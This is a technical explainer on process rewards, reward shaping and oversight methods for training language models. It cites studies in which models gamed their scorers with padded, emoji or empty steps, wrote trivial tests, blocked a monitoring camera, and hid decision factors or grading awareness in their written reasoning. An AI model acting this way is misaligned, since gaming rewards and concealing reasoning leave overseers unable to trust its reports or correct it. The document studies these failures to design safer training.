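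Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, rewarding right answers and adding the sum of the step scores. The model began writing steps that were just a single word or an emoji. In one attempt, the scorer gave each of these steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but the whole attempt earned 146. After one pass through the training questions, the model solved 11.2% of the test problems, compared with 24.9% before training and 30.6% for a model rewarded only for right answers.

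Models also pad their steps outside mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning, describes a web agent rewarded for each step that kept filling in fields without ever submitting the form. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for writing good critiques learned to repeat the same critique. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, until the researchers told the judge to check for repetition first.

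Other ways of combining the scores remove the reward for padding:

| Rule | Ten steps at 0.8 | Four steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the scores | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| Take the lowest score | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Reward only changes in score | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Subtract 0.9, count anything above zero as zero, then add up | −1.0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues proposed the last two rules. To reward changes, they give each step its own score minus the score of the next step. They leave out the last step's score because the reward for a right answer covers it. The scores in between cancel, so the total is the first step's score, however many steps follow. Under the other rule, a step can lose reward but never earn any, so adding steps cannot raise the total.

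Averaging the scores would also put the shorter solution first. But Gao and colleagues found that an average can still favour a solution that repeats its last sentence enough times, because repeating a step that scores well raises the average.

Gao and colleagues reached 31.4% using both of their rules, less than one percentage point better than rewarding right answers alone. So the rules prevented the damage, but the step scores added little.

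### The lowest score rewards saying nothing

A solution that consists only of "Let's solve this step by step" contains no mistakes. If the scorer gives that sentence 0.99, the solution's lowest score is 0.99, which is higher than the lowest score of either solution in the table.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared summing the step rewards with taking their minimum, using a scorer they had trained on PRM800K's human labels. With the sum, training collapsed after about 25 updates. One attempt from that run illustrates why. It had three planning steps followed by six solving steps, and some of the solving steps were wrong. Summing made the planning more likely and the solving less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Taking the minimum made all nine steps less likely, with the largest drop at the first wrong step.

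With the minimum, the best saved version of a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.3% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 48.3% for the best version rewarded for right answers, and it needed only about 30% as many updates. If training continued, the model started to game the scorer at around update 270, replying with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer rated each step without access to later ones, so it couldn't detect that a harmless remark was the whole answer. Every run that relied on the scorer alone ended in gaming. Supplying an answer key for a tenth of the questions prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%.

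In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) produced the same kind of collapse with the Qwen group's 7-billion-parameter scorer, which had scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. They trained a small model on AIME problems using only the scorer's lowest mark as the reward. Within 100 updates, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the model answered every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The same scorer had resisted the team's direct attempts to raise its marks for flawed solutions by inserting specially chosen text. Neither its benchmark score nor its resistance to deliberate attack showed that it was safe to train against.

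The team also used a second scorer, from Skywork, which estimates the chance of success, and took its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. A model this small would solve few AIME problems in any case, so the rise in reward is more informative than the low accuracy. To find out how much of the rise came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain remained after the rewording, but with accuracy so low, it is hardly evidence of better reasoning.

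Scorers are also less reliable on harder problems, where an overseer most wants to use them. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that many correct solutions to hard problems got low scores. They therefore use step scores only for questions on which every attempt fails, and compare each step's score total with the average for that question. They prove that a habit that raises all these totals by the same amount earns no extra reward. Padding can still be rewarded, because one attempt can add more steps than another.

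Rewarding steps only when the result is right keeps a model from collecting rewards without ever finishing. In *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026), removing this condition from a learned score made accuracy fall late in training. But a model that always fails at first gets no reward for any of its steps, as *What Broke & Why* points out.

Wrongly accepting a step does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, as with result checks, and the difference can be larger for steps. *RoboStep* (2026) trained simulated robots with a checker that decided when each step was complete. When the checker made no errors, the robots succeeded 94.0% of the time. Success fell to 66.0% when it rejected 30% of finished steps, and to 21.8% when it accepted 30% of unfinished ones. After a wrong rejection the robot can try again, but a wrong acceptance gives it a bonus and moves it on to a step it isn't ready for.

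### Written steps and the computation behind them

Even a perfect scorer can judge only what the model writes. The model's internal computation produces both the written steps and the answer. The steps are usually related to that computation, but they may leave out something that affected the answer.

This matters less if the text is the product, as with a written proof, which a reader can check regardless of how the model found it. It matters a great deal if the overseer wants to know how the model makes decisions, such as whether it uses an applicant's nationality to decide on a loan.

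Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Many tests of it put a suggested answer in the question and check whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that two models from early 2025 seldom did: Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%. Models also make mistakes in their written steps and correct them without comment, as when the solution to Jo's problem dropped the minus sign and later restored it.

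*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted suggestions, which are artificial. For example, a model might argue that X is larger than Y and, when asked the reverse question, that Y is larger than X. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews other tests on which reasoning models also did better, though results varied by model and task.

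The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 reasoned at significant rates about being graded and did not always put this reasoning into words. Mythos 5's reasoning text was also somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

How much the text matters to the answer depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by a 9-billion-parameter model, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model depends on what it has written, the error should carry through to the answer:

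| Task | Accuracy without the error | Error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The errors in school mathematics were of a different kind from the others, but Jia and Mu found the same pattern when they compared errors of the same kind. On easy tasks, then, a step scorer may be judging text that the model barely uses. Written steps better reflect what the model uses on hard tasks, but scorers also make more mistakes on those tasks.

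It is also hard to tell from the text which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models 50 times from each step and counted a step as consequential if it clearly changed the chance of reaching the same final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps did. In one solution, two steps began with almost the same words about a possible error. One changed nothing, but in the other the model found a wrong sign, which raised the chance from 52% to 94%.

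The team then trained models to spot consequential steps by reading. In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked highest were consequential. In solutions with right answers, only 8% to 16% were, although the restarts were consistent enough to allow about 72%. These results suggest that a scorer will struggle to judge from the text how much a step helped. They are weaker evidence about scorers that judge validity because, as Du and colleagues note, a step can be logically necessary and still leave the chance of a right answer unchanged if the model would have reached that answer anyway.

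Rewarding or penalising the reasoning text itself can make it less informative.

### Approving each step in advance

A model can also game a step reward by using one step to make a later one easier. Suppose it writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer gives 0.9 for any set of correct tests, thorough or not. The program then gets 1.0 if the tests are easy and 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the program's reward to the tests' reward when it credits the tests, so easy tests get 1.9 and thorough ones get 1.5.

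*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because training adjusts each step using only that step's own reward. In the example, both sets of tests earn 0.9, so training doesn't push the model towards easy ones. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer judges how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, before it has any consequences. Any planning the model learns this way has to make sense to the overseer.

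The Google DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards:

- **Writing tests, then code.** With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and earned high rewards for poor programs. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.
- **Deciding on loans.** The model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. Both models avoided the penalty, but changing the nationality on an application affected only the decisions of the model with ordinary training.
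- **Pushing a box into a hole.** In a simple grid world, a camera ends the task once it sees a box go in. An agent that planned many moves ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for both. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, and had only two steps. They are good demonstrations of the mechanism, but they don't show how well it would work over hundreds of steps.

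The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. In the loan task, the team also tried calculating the approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, and the gaming came back. Monte Carlo step labels are calculated the same way, and they are also noisy. They would bring later results back into the reward, so an overseer who uses MONA can't rely on them.

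MONA also can't stop a cheat that fits into a single step, such as code that detects each test and returns the expected answer. The overseer has to choose steps small enough to judge, and then judge each one.

A model trained with MONA won't learn strategies that the overseer can't follow, whether harmful or brilliant, so the restriction that makes it safer also limits its performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as excellent. An overseer approving moves in advance would probably have marked it down. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time and recommended better monitoring first.

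### Byrnes's objections

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes criticised an earlier form of this proposal. He agrees that it solves a narrow problem, because training can no longer reinforce a step for the power or resources it brings later. His objections concern the method's drawbacks and the problems it leaves unsolved.

Byrnes expects judging steps to take a great deal of work for advanced systems. An AI designing an aircraft might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to treat its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an overseer who hasn't followed the project can't tell it from thousands of others that sound just as sensible. The model learns only what the overseer approves, so the overseer has to recognise the useful proposal, which could mean redoing much of the model's work.

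The *MONA* paper partly answers Byrnes without naming him. Judging a plan is usually easier than making one, and the overseer can hand the judgement to a research team or a prediction market. The overseer can also train each step on the results of the next few, which recovers some performance but brings back some of the risk. In the grid world, even quite inaccurate approval led to good behaviour once the agent could plan a few moves ahead.

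The grid-world result doesn't resolve the objection, because the researchers calculated the approval from a solution they already had and then added noise, while Byrnes's overseer has no such solution. Until someone tests MONA on a long project, the objection stands for work that depends on knowledge built up along the way, and is weaker for work that an expert can judge one step at a time.

Byrnes's other main objection is that a model can acquire long-term goals even if training never rewards them. An overseer approves steps partly because of their expected consequences, so a model that cares about those consequences will often win approval. It may then act on that concern in a situation where the overseer would disapprove, and correction would come too late. Byrnes assumes a future AI design that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, and is less worried about systems that learn almost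 entirely by imitating people. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA doesn't guarantee a model won't game its rewards over several steps, though it removes an incentive to do so. They say MONA may turn out to be necessary but not sufficient.

### When step rewards are safer than outcome rewards

Step rewards are safer than result rewards if the model can influence how its result is measured, gaming that measurement takes several steps, and the overseer can recognise a good step before seeing what it leads to. The reward for each step must also not depend on later steps, which an ordinary process reward doesn't ensure.

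In other cases, step rewards tend to make the model exploit the step scorer instead of the answer key. It may pad its solution with extra steps if the step scores are added up, or write nothing of substance if only the lowest score counts. Errors in the answer key still matter if the step scores are estimates of success, and the model may still neglect qualities that the scorer doesn't cover.

An overseer can test a scorer by training a small model against it and checking the model's answers against a key not used in the reward. A trial of 100 updates would have exposed the collapse that Tiwari and colleagues found but missed the one that Cheng and colleagues saw at update 270. Each of Cheng and colleagues' updates used 512 attempts, so a trial would need about 138,000 attempts to reach that point. At the running example's $0.11 per attempt, it would cost about $15,200, far more than the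 $1,100 for the example's whole training. But the example needs only 10,000 attempts, or about 20 updates of that size, so an overseer could run a trial as long as the full training for $1,100 and repeat it before extending the training.

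## Combining the two kinds of reward

A model learns nothing from an answer key on a question where all its attempts fail, and a model trained only on a step scorer tends to game it. Using the two together can reduce both problems, but how well depends on how the overseer combines them.

### Adding step scores to the outcome reward

Suppose a web agent has to order a book in three steps: find the book, fill in the order form and submit it. A submitted order earns a reward of 1. To speed up learning, the overseer adds 0.3 each time the agent finds the book and 0.3 each time it fills in the form. The agent can now clear the form and fill it in again any number of times, earning 0.3 each time.

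In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a real case from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add step rewards without this problem. The overseer gives every situation a number, called its potential and written Φ, and each step earns the change in potential:

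added reward = Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the book | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Fill in the form | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Submit it | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 |

The total reward for the attempt is 1, the same as with no added rewards. Clearing the form subtracts 0.3, and filling it in again only restores that amount.

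As with rewards for progress, the values in between cancel, leaving the final potential minus the starting one. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general formula. If every attempt at a task starts at the same potential and ends at zero, the added rewards change every total by the same amount, so the best behaviour stays the best. This holds even if the overseer chooses the potentials badly, although learning may then be slower. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some kinds of learner, adding these rewards has the same effect as changing the learner's starting estimates of what each choice is worth.

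The potential has to be zero wherever an attempt can end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. If a filled-in form kept its potential of 0.6 when the attempt ended, the agent could get a reward of 0.6 by giving up there.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best behaviour, unless the overseer knows more about the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can do this. Suppose success earns a reward of 1. One route passes a milestone worth 0.3 and succeeds 70% of the time, while another avoids the milestone and succeeds 90% of the time. With the bonus, the worse route earns 1.0 on average and the better one earns 0.9. Under the potential rule, the agent would give the 0.3 back at the end.

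Other bonuses can be safe when more is known about the task. Tsao and colleagues proved that their bonus for resembling successful attempts leaves the best behaviour unchanged if each action always has the same effect in the same situation.

Many training programs also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number γ below 1 for each step of delay. The added reward must then be γΦ(after) − Φ(before). Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent fills in the form and then clears it. The correct rule gives +0.24 and then −0.33, which comes to −0.057 after discounting. The agent would get the same total for doing nothing for two steps. If the overseer leaves γ out of the rule, the loop earns +0.03 after discounting and doing nothing earns 0, so the agent gains by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps in a loop can still earn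 a positive reward under the correct rule, but the loop as a whole can't raise the total.

The guarantee is harder to use with language models. Many training methods give a whole attempt a single reward, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that the potential differences then reduce to the score of the finished answer. Setting that final potential to zero would leave no extra reward to add. The rule is therefore useful only if training rewards each step separately. Standardising rewards within a group of attempts also departs from the theorem, and *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, treats the theorem as support for its design, not as a guarantee.

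*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses a different safeguard. Its method adds a step score to each attempt's outcome reward. If the attempt is wrong, the method first subtracts the average step score of the wrong attempts at that question. In one wrong solution, the model assumed without justification that four variables were equal, then reasoned fluently to the wrong maximum. Its step score was 0.736 and the average for wrong attempts was 0.643, so its bonus was only 0.093. Because the subtraction lowers the reward of wrong attempts and leaves right ones unchanged, it also changes what training favours, though the paper describes it as merely reducing noise.

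A 1.5-billion-parameter model rewarded for both results and steps reached 74.9% on MATH-500 with eight attempts per question, compared with 69.7% when rewarded for results alone with sixteen attempts. At the running example's prices, producing an attempt and checking its result and steps by machine costs $0.12, so eight attempts would cost $0.96, three times as much as sixteen attempts with only their results checked.

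### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

VeriGate, which Agrawal and colleagues published in May 2026, saves part of that cost by using the scorer only when the answer key can't tell the attempts apart. For each question, the training program follows these rules:

1. The model makes eight attempts, and the answer key marks them.
2. If some are right and some wrong, the program uses the outcome reward alone.
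3. If all are right, it doesn't use the scorer, and the model learns nothing from the question.
4. If all are wrong, the scorer marks every step. The program adds each step's mark to the marks of all later steps in the same attempt. It then subtracts the average of these totals across the group and divides by their standard deviation.

The table applies the last rule to two failed attempts, to keep the example short:

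| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A, marks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Attempt A, push | +1.70 | +0.27 | −1.01 |
| Attempt B, marks | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Attempt B, push | +0.74 | −0.69 | −1.01 |

Step 1 gets a larger push in attempt A because a better step follows it. The rule also favours early steps because they have more later marks to add. If every step in both attempts scored 0.9, the totals would be 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, and the program would push against step 3 although it was as good as step 1.

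On the MATH dataset, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of questions before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the questions. If the scorer reads 40% of attempts, the average cost per attempt in the running example is $0.06 instead of $0.12. On a harder dataset, the model failed every attempt on about 80% of questions, which would raise the cost to $0.10.

The table gives the same model's accuracy after training with different rewards, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems:

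| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 24.8% |
| Outcome only, with a corrected training method | 26.6% |
| Step scores only, multiplied together | 10.0% |
| Multiplied step scores, used only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step pushes on every question | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from restricting when the scorer affects the reward. That restriction raised the multiplied scores from 10.0% to 26.7%, and VeriGate's more careful treatment of individual steps added about one point. The corrected outcome-only method, which uses no scorer, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate.

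Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20% over the original outcome-only method. That figure is the average of the relative gains on the six sets, and one set accounts for about two thirds of it. A 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. On AIME, the model solved three of 30 problems instead of two.

VeriGate relies on the scorer for the hardest questions, where scorers make the most mistakes. In a separate test, the team trained the model on questions it had still failed after a first round of training. The share of right answers stayed close to zero with every reward. But VeriGate's solutions scored 0.142 on a second scorer that played no part in training, compared with 0.033 for the model trained on multiplied step scores, which suggests less gaming.

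An overseer can also do the reverse and reward some things only when an attempt succeeds. *What Broke & Why* recommends this for extras such as efficiency, once the model succeeds some of the time. It advises rewarding safety and correct structure whether or not the attempt succeeds.

### Inspecting steps at random

In most training runs, it is too expensive to have people inspect every attempt, but an overseer can check all the results by program and have people read the steps of a random sample. As with fines for reward hacking, cheating loses on average if p × P > G, where p is the share of attempts inspected, P is the penalty (the fine plus the lost reward) and G is the gain from cheating. If G is 1, inspecting 10% of attempts with a penalty of 10 breaks even, and so does inspecting 50% with a penalty of 2. If inspectors notice only half the cheating they read, these penalties have to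 double.

Lazear credits this approach to a 1974 paper by the economists Becker and Stigler. In his example, a politician posts a large bond on taking office and loses it if caught doing wrong. The size of the bond limits the penalty, but an overseer can penalize a model by any amount and so can inspect it less often.

But a model in training learns from the rewards it gets rather than working out the odds in advance, as a politician can. With a 10% chance of inspection, nine out of ten cheating attempts still earn the extra reward, and training reinforces them. The variance of the penalty, p(1 − p)P², is 9 for the rare inspections and 1 for the frequent ones.

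Suppose the overseer doubles both penalties, to 20 and 4, so that cheating loses 1 on average. The variances become 36 and 4. For the loss to equal two standard errors, training needs 4 × 36 = 144 cheating attempts with rare inspections but only 16 with frequent ones. If 1% of attempts cheat, the costs are:

| Share inspected | Penalty | Attempts needed | Inspections | Cost at $5 per inspection |
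|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 14,400 | 1,440 | $7,200 |
| 50% | 4 | 1,600 | 800 | $4,000 |

The model therefore learns the same thing for less money here if inspection is frequent. Rare inspection is cheaper if the run has to be long for other reasons, because inspecting half of 100,000 attempts would cost $250,000.

Large penalties also distort comparisons within a group. Suppose three of eight attempts are right, four are wrong, and inspectors catch the last one cheating, so its reward is 1 − 10 = −9. After standardising, the right attempts get a push of +0.56, the wrong ones +0.24 and the cheat −2.62, so the program makes the wrong answers more likely. Without the inspection, the wrong answers would have had a push of −1, but the cheat would have had +1.

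Inspectors can learn more per attempt by reading those that a step scorer is uncertain about, as ActPRM does when choosing solutions to label. This works well for improving the scorer but deters cheating poorly, because nobody reads a cheat that the scorer confidently accepts. An overseer who inspects 10% of attempts could choose half of them from the uncertain ones and the other half at random. A confidently accepted cheat would then face about a 5% chance of inspection, so the penalty would have to exceed 20 to deter a cheat that gains 1.

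### Rewarding intermediate results

Barzel argued that separate firms trade where output is easy to measure, and an overseer can similarly divide a long task where its intermediate results are easy to measure. For example, a program for processing invoices might first have to produce a correct table of amounts, which a test can check before the model continues.

In the ten-step task where the model gets each step right half the time, only about 2% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If the overseer can also check the result after step 5, one attempt in 32 passes that check and 40% of groups contain at least one pass, so the model can start learning the first half long before it can finish the task.

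Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method called BEACON in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*. BEACON detects milestones from changes in a simulated environment, such as an agent picking up or heating an object, so it needs no step scorer. Reaching a milestone also rewards the steps leading to it, with 5% less for each step further back. BEACON compares these steps only with those of other attempts that reached the same milestone, then adds the result to the usual training signal for the whole attempt.

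*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses milestones on websites, where progress is harder to detect. In its method, MiRA, a language model breaks each task into subgoals and checks which ones the agent reaches. To find the total on an invoice, for example, the agent has to open the invoices page, search for the invoice, open it and read the total. A second network learns to predict progress from these checks, and the agent earns a reward for increases in predicted progress as well as for the final result.

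| Method | Tasks | Success, outcome reward only | Success, milestones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEACON, 1.5 billion parameters | Household, short | 76.7% | 96.8% |
| | Household, long | 53.5% | 92.9% |
| | Shopping | 56.8% | 75.6% |
| | Science experiments | 21.1% | 45.3% |
| MiRA, 12 billion parameters | Websites, 165 selected tasks | 35.1% | 43.0% |
| | Websites, all 812 tasks | 24.0% | 30.4% |

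BEACON's gains are much larger than MiRA's, but progress is reliably measurable in its simulated worlds, and its "long" household tasks are those that need more than seven actions. MiRA's results are more informative about messy tasks. With a different starting model, MiRA scored 41.2% and the outcome-only method scored 38.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Some of BEACON's gain is possible without milestones. GiGPO, a 2025 method, compares the actions that different attempts took in the same situation, so it depends on attempts having situations in common. It succeeded on 79.5% of the long household tasks in the BEACON experiments.

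Milestones can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. On the household tasks, BEACON reached 60% success after 50 rounds of training, while outcome rewards took 120. If the running example had the same ratio and checking milestones added $0.01 per attempt, the training bill would fall from $2,000 to about $1,250. MiRA's checks cost more because a large language model has to read the attempts, but the finished agent doesn't need the checks to run.

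A model can reach a milestone in a way that makes the rest of the task harder. When Wang, Yan and colleagues removed the outcome reward and kept only the milestone rewards, average success on the household tasks fell from 91.4% to 23.4%. On the shopping tasks it fell only from 75.6% to 67.9%, which was still better than with outcome rewards alone. They suggest the drop was smaller because reaching milestones in the shopping tasks is more closely tied to finishing them.

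The milestones can also be wrong. In tests of MiRA's subgoals, 79% of the attempts that completed every subgoal succeeded at the task, and 40% of successful attempts missed at least one subgoal. Some of those successful attempts had found another valid route, which a large milestone reward would teach the agent to avoid. MiRA's reward resembles a potential difference but leaves out the discount, and its developers acknowledge that Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply. They found that giving progress too much weight lowered the success rate.

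*MileGPO* (2026) looks for milestones in the model's own attempts. It treats situations that recur in successful attempts as candidates, then tests whether they mark real progress, because a situation can recur in those attempts without having helped.

Agents can also do everything right and still fail for reasons outside their control, such as a shop running out of stock. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording separately how well the agent did its part and whether the user got what they wanted. With a single combined score, an overseer can't tell whether the agent searched badly or the item was out of stock.

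## The choice worked through for a proof, a software repair and a long-range forecast

An answer key can't show whether a proof is valid, a test suite passes some broken repairs, and a ten-year forecast has no result for ten years. The cost formula for all three includes a set-up cost F, m attempts that each cost a to produce and k to check, and N uses, of which a share e go wrong at a cost of L each. In the tables, "sourced" marks a published figure, "derived" a figure calculated from published ones, and "assumed" a guess that an overseer should replace.

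### A proof

Many theorems have no final answer to check, and a right answer doesn't make a proof valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 expert judges mark 5,062 proofs that language models wrote for competition problems. On problems with a final answer, requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

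The judges needed four weeks. At that pace, 100,000 training attempts would take them about a year and a half. Two judges reading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs. Experts first scored a sample of proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The grader read a proof, listed the problems it found and gave a score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the experts' score.

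A grader could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors. So experts also rated the grader's critiques, and the team trained a second model to predict those ratings. Multiplying the grader's reward by the second model's rating raised the average rating from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. The 0.96 comes from the same model that supplied the reward, so it may overstate the improvement.

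The team then used the grader to train a model to write proofs and assess its own work, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the assessment. Suppose the grader gives a proof 0.5. If the model also gives the proof 0.5 and explains why, its reward is at most 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.62. If it gives the proof a perfect 1, its reward is at most 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.50.

Better proofs have subtler errors, so the grader needed new labels. The team ran the grader several times on each new proof and had the second model check every problem it reported. If the second model confirmed enough of the critiques with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed none of the critiques, the proof got 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

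Experts scored the finished model's best proofs for the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, at 118 out of 120. The best human score was 90. The model found its proofs by searching through many candidates and grading each one 64 times, so the result doesn't show how reliable a single grading is.

Grading a proof once is cheap. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had models mark Olympiad proofs against a reference solution. The cost per proof ranged from $0.0016 for an open model to $0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, which agreed with human markers no more often than the open model did. Using three cheap models together cost about $0.009. When a proof had to pass all three, they accepted 77.7% of the good proofs, but about one in seven of the proofs they accepted were bad. Since about a third of all the proofs were good, they must have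 accepted about 6.8% of the bad ones. The reward gap J is then 0.777 − 0.068, or about 0.71, and training needs roughly twice as many attempts as with a perfect verifier.

### A formal proof checks every step at once

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Lean checks every step to verify the whole proof, so checking the steps costs no more than checking the result. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) reports an average of 0.16 to 0.18 seconds per proof on a machine with 72 processors. At an assumed $4 an hour for the machine, checking a proof costs about $0.0002.

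Lean also reports where a proof fails. In an example from *VERITAS* (2026), a proof-search method, five attempts at a theorem all failed at the same step. The program kept the five verified steps before that one and searched for another way to finish. An overseer could reward those verified steps without paying for a step scorer.

A careless set-up can still reward bad work. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on a checking service, warns that if a verifier accepted the placeholder, unsound axioms or a reworded theorem, the model would learn to game the reward. The overseer has to set the theorem's statement in advance and reject any submission that changes it.

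The statement itself can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it can pass, so a model would waste every attempt. A trivially true statement would do more harm, because the model would be rewarded for trivial proofs.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is weak evidence that checking helps, because three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

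Writing formal proofs used to be the main obstacle. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many problems in English as the best formal system solved in Lean. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes how, by October 2026, AI agents on $200 subscriptions had turned a 145-page research paper into Lean in about 36 hours. Formalization is still hard where Lean's library lacks the necessary definitions and lemmas. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) found that success on 341 advanced tasks depended more on a model's ability to build these than on the branch of mathematics.

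The table compares three ways to reward a model for competition-level proofs:

| Term | Answer key | Three model judges | Lean | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | $0 | $0 | $20,000 | Assumed: 10,000 formal statements at $2 each |
| m | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | Assumed; doubling for judges derived |
| a | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.50 | Assumed |
| k | Almost nothing | $0.009 | $0.0002 | Judges sourced; Lean's time sourced, its price assumed |
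| e | 20% | 10% | 2% | Assumed |
| N | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Assumed |
| L | $5 | $5 | $5 | Assumed |
| Training | $10,000 | $21,800 | $70,000 | |
| Faults | $100,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | |
| **Total** | **$110,000** | **$71,800** | **$80,000** | |

The 20% for the answer key is within the range that Dekoninck and colleagues found. The 10% for the judges is a little below Grayzel's one in seven, because a trained model should write fewer bad proofs. The 10% will be too low if the model learns to exploit the judges.

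The judges are the cheapest option by a narrow margin. The least certain number is the $0.50 cost of writing an attempt in Lean, and Lean becomes the cheapest option if that falls below about $0.42. It is probably falling fast. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 and could do it in 30 hours by November. Time isn't the same as cost, but the cost needs to fall by only 16% to change the choice. Even at $0.50 per attempt, Lean becomes the cheapest option if a faulty proof costs more than about $6.

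### A software repair

Suppose a model fixes bugs in a company's software. A test suite checks the result. If a run takes a few minutes, it is reasonable to assume the computing costs $0.02. A reviewer checks the steps by reading each change and the commands that led to it. If that takes half an hour at $100 an hour, it costs $50. On these assumptions, reviewing an attempt costs 2,500 times as much as testing it.

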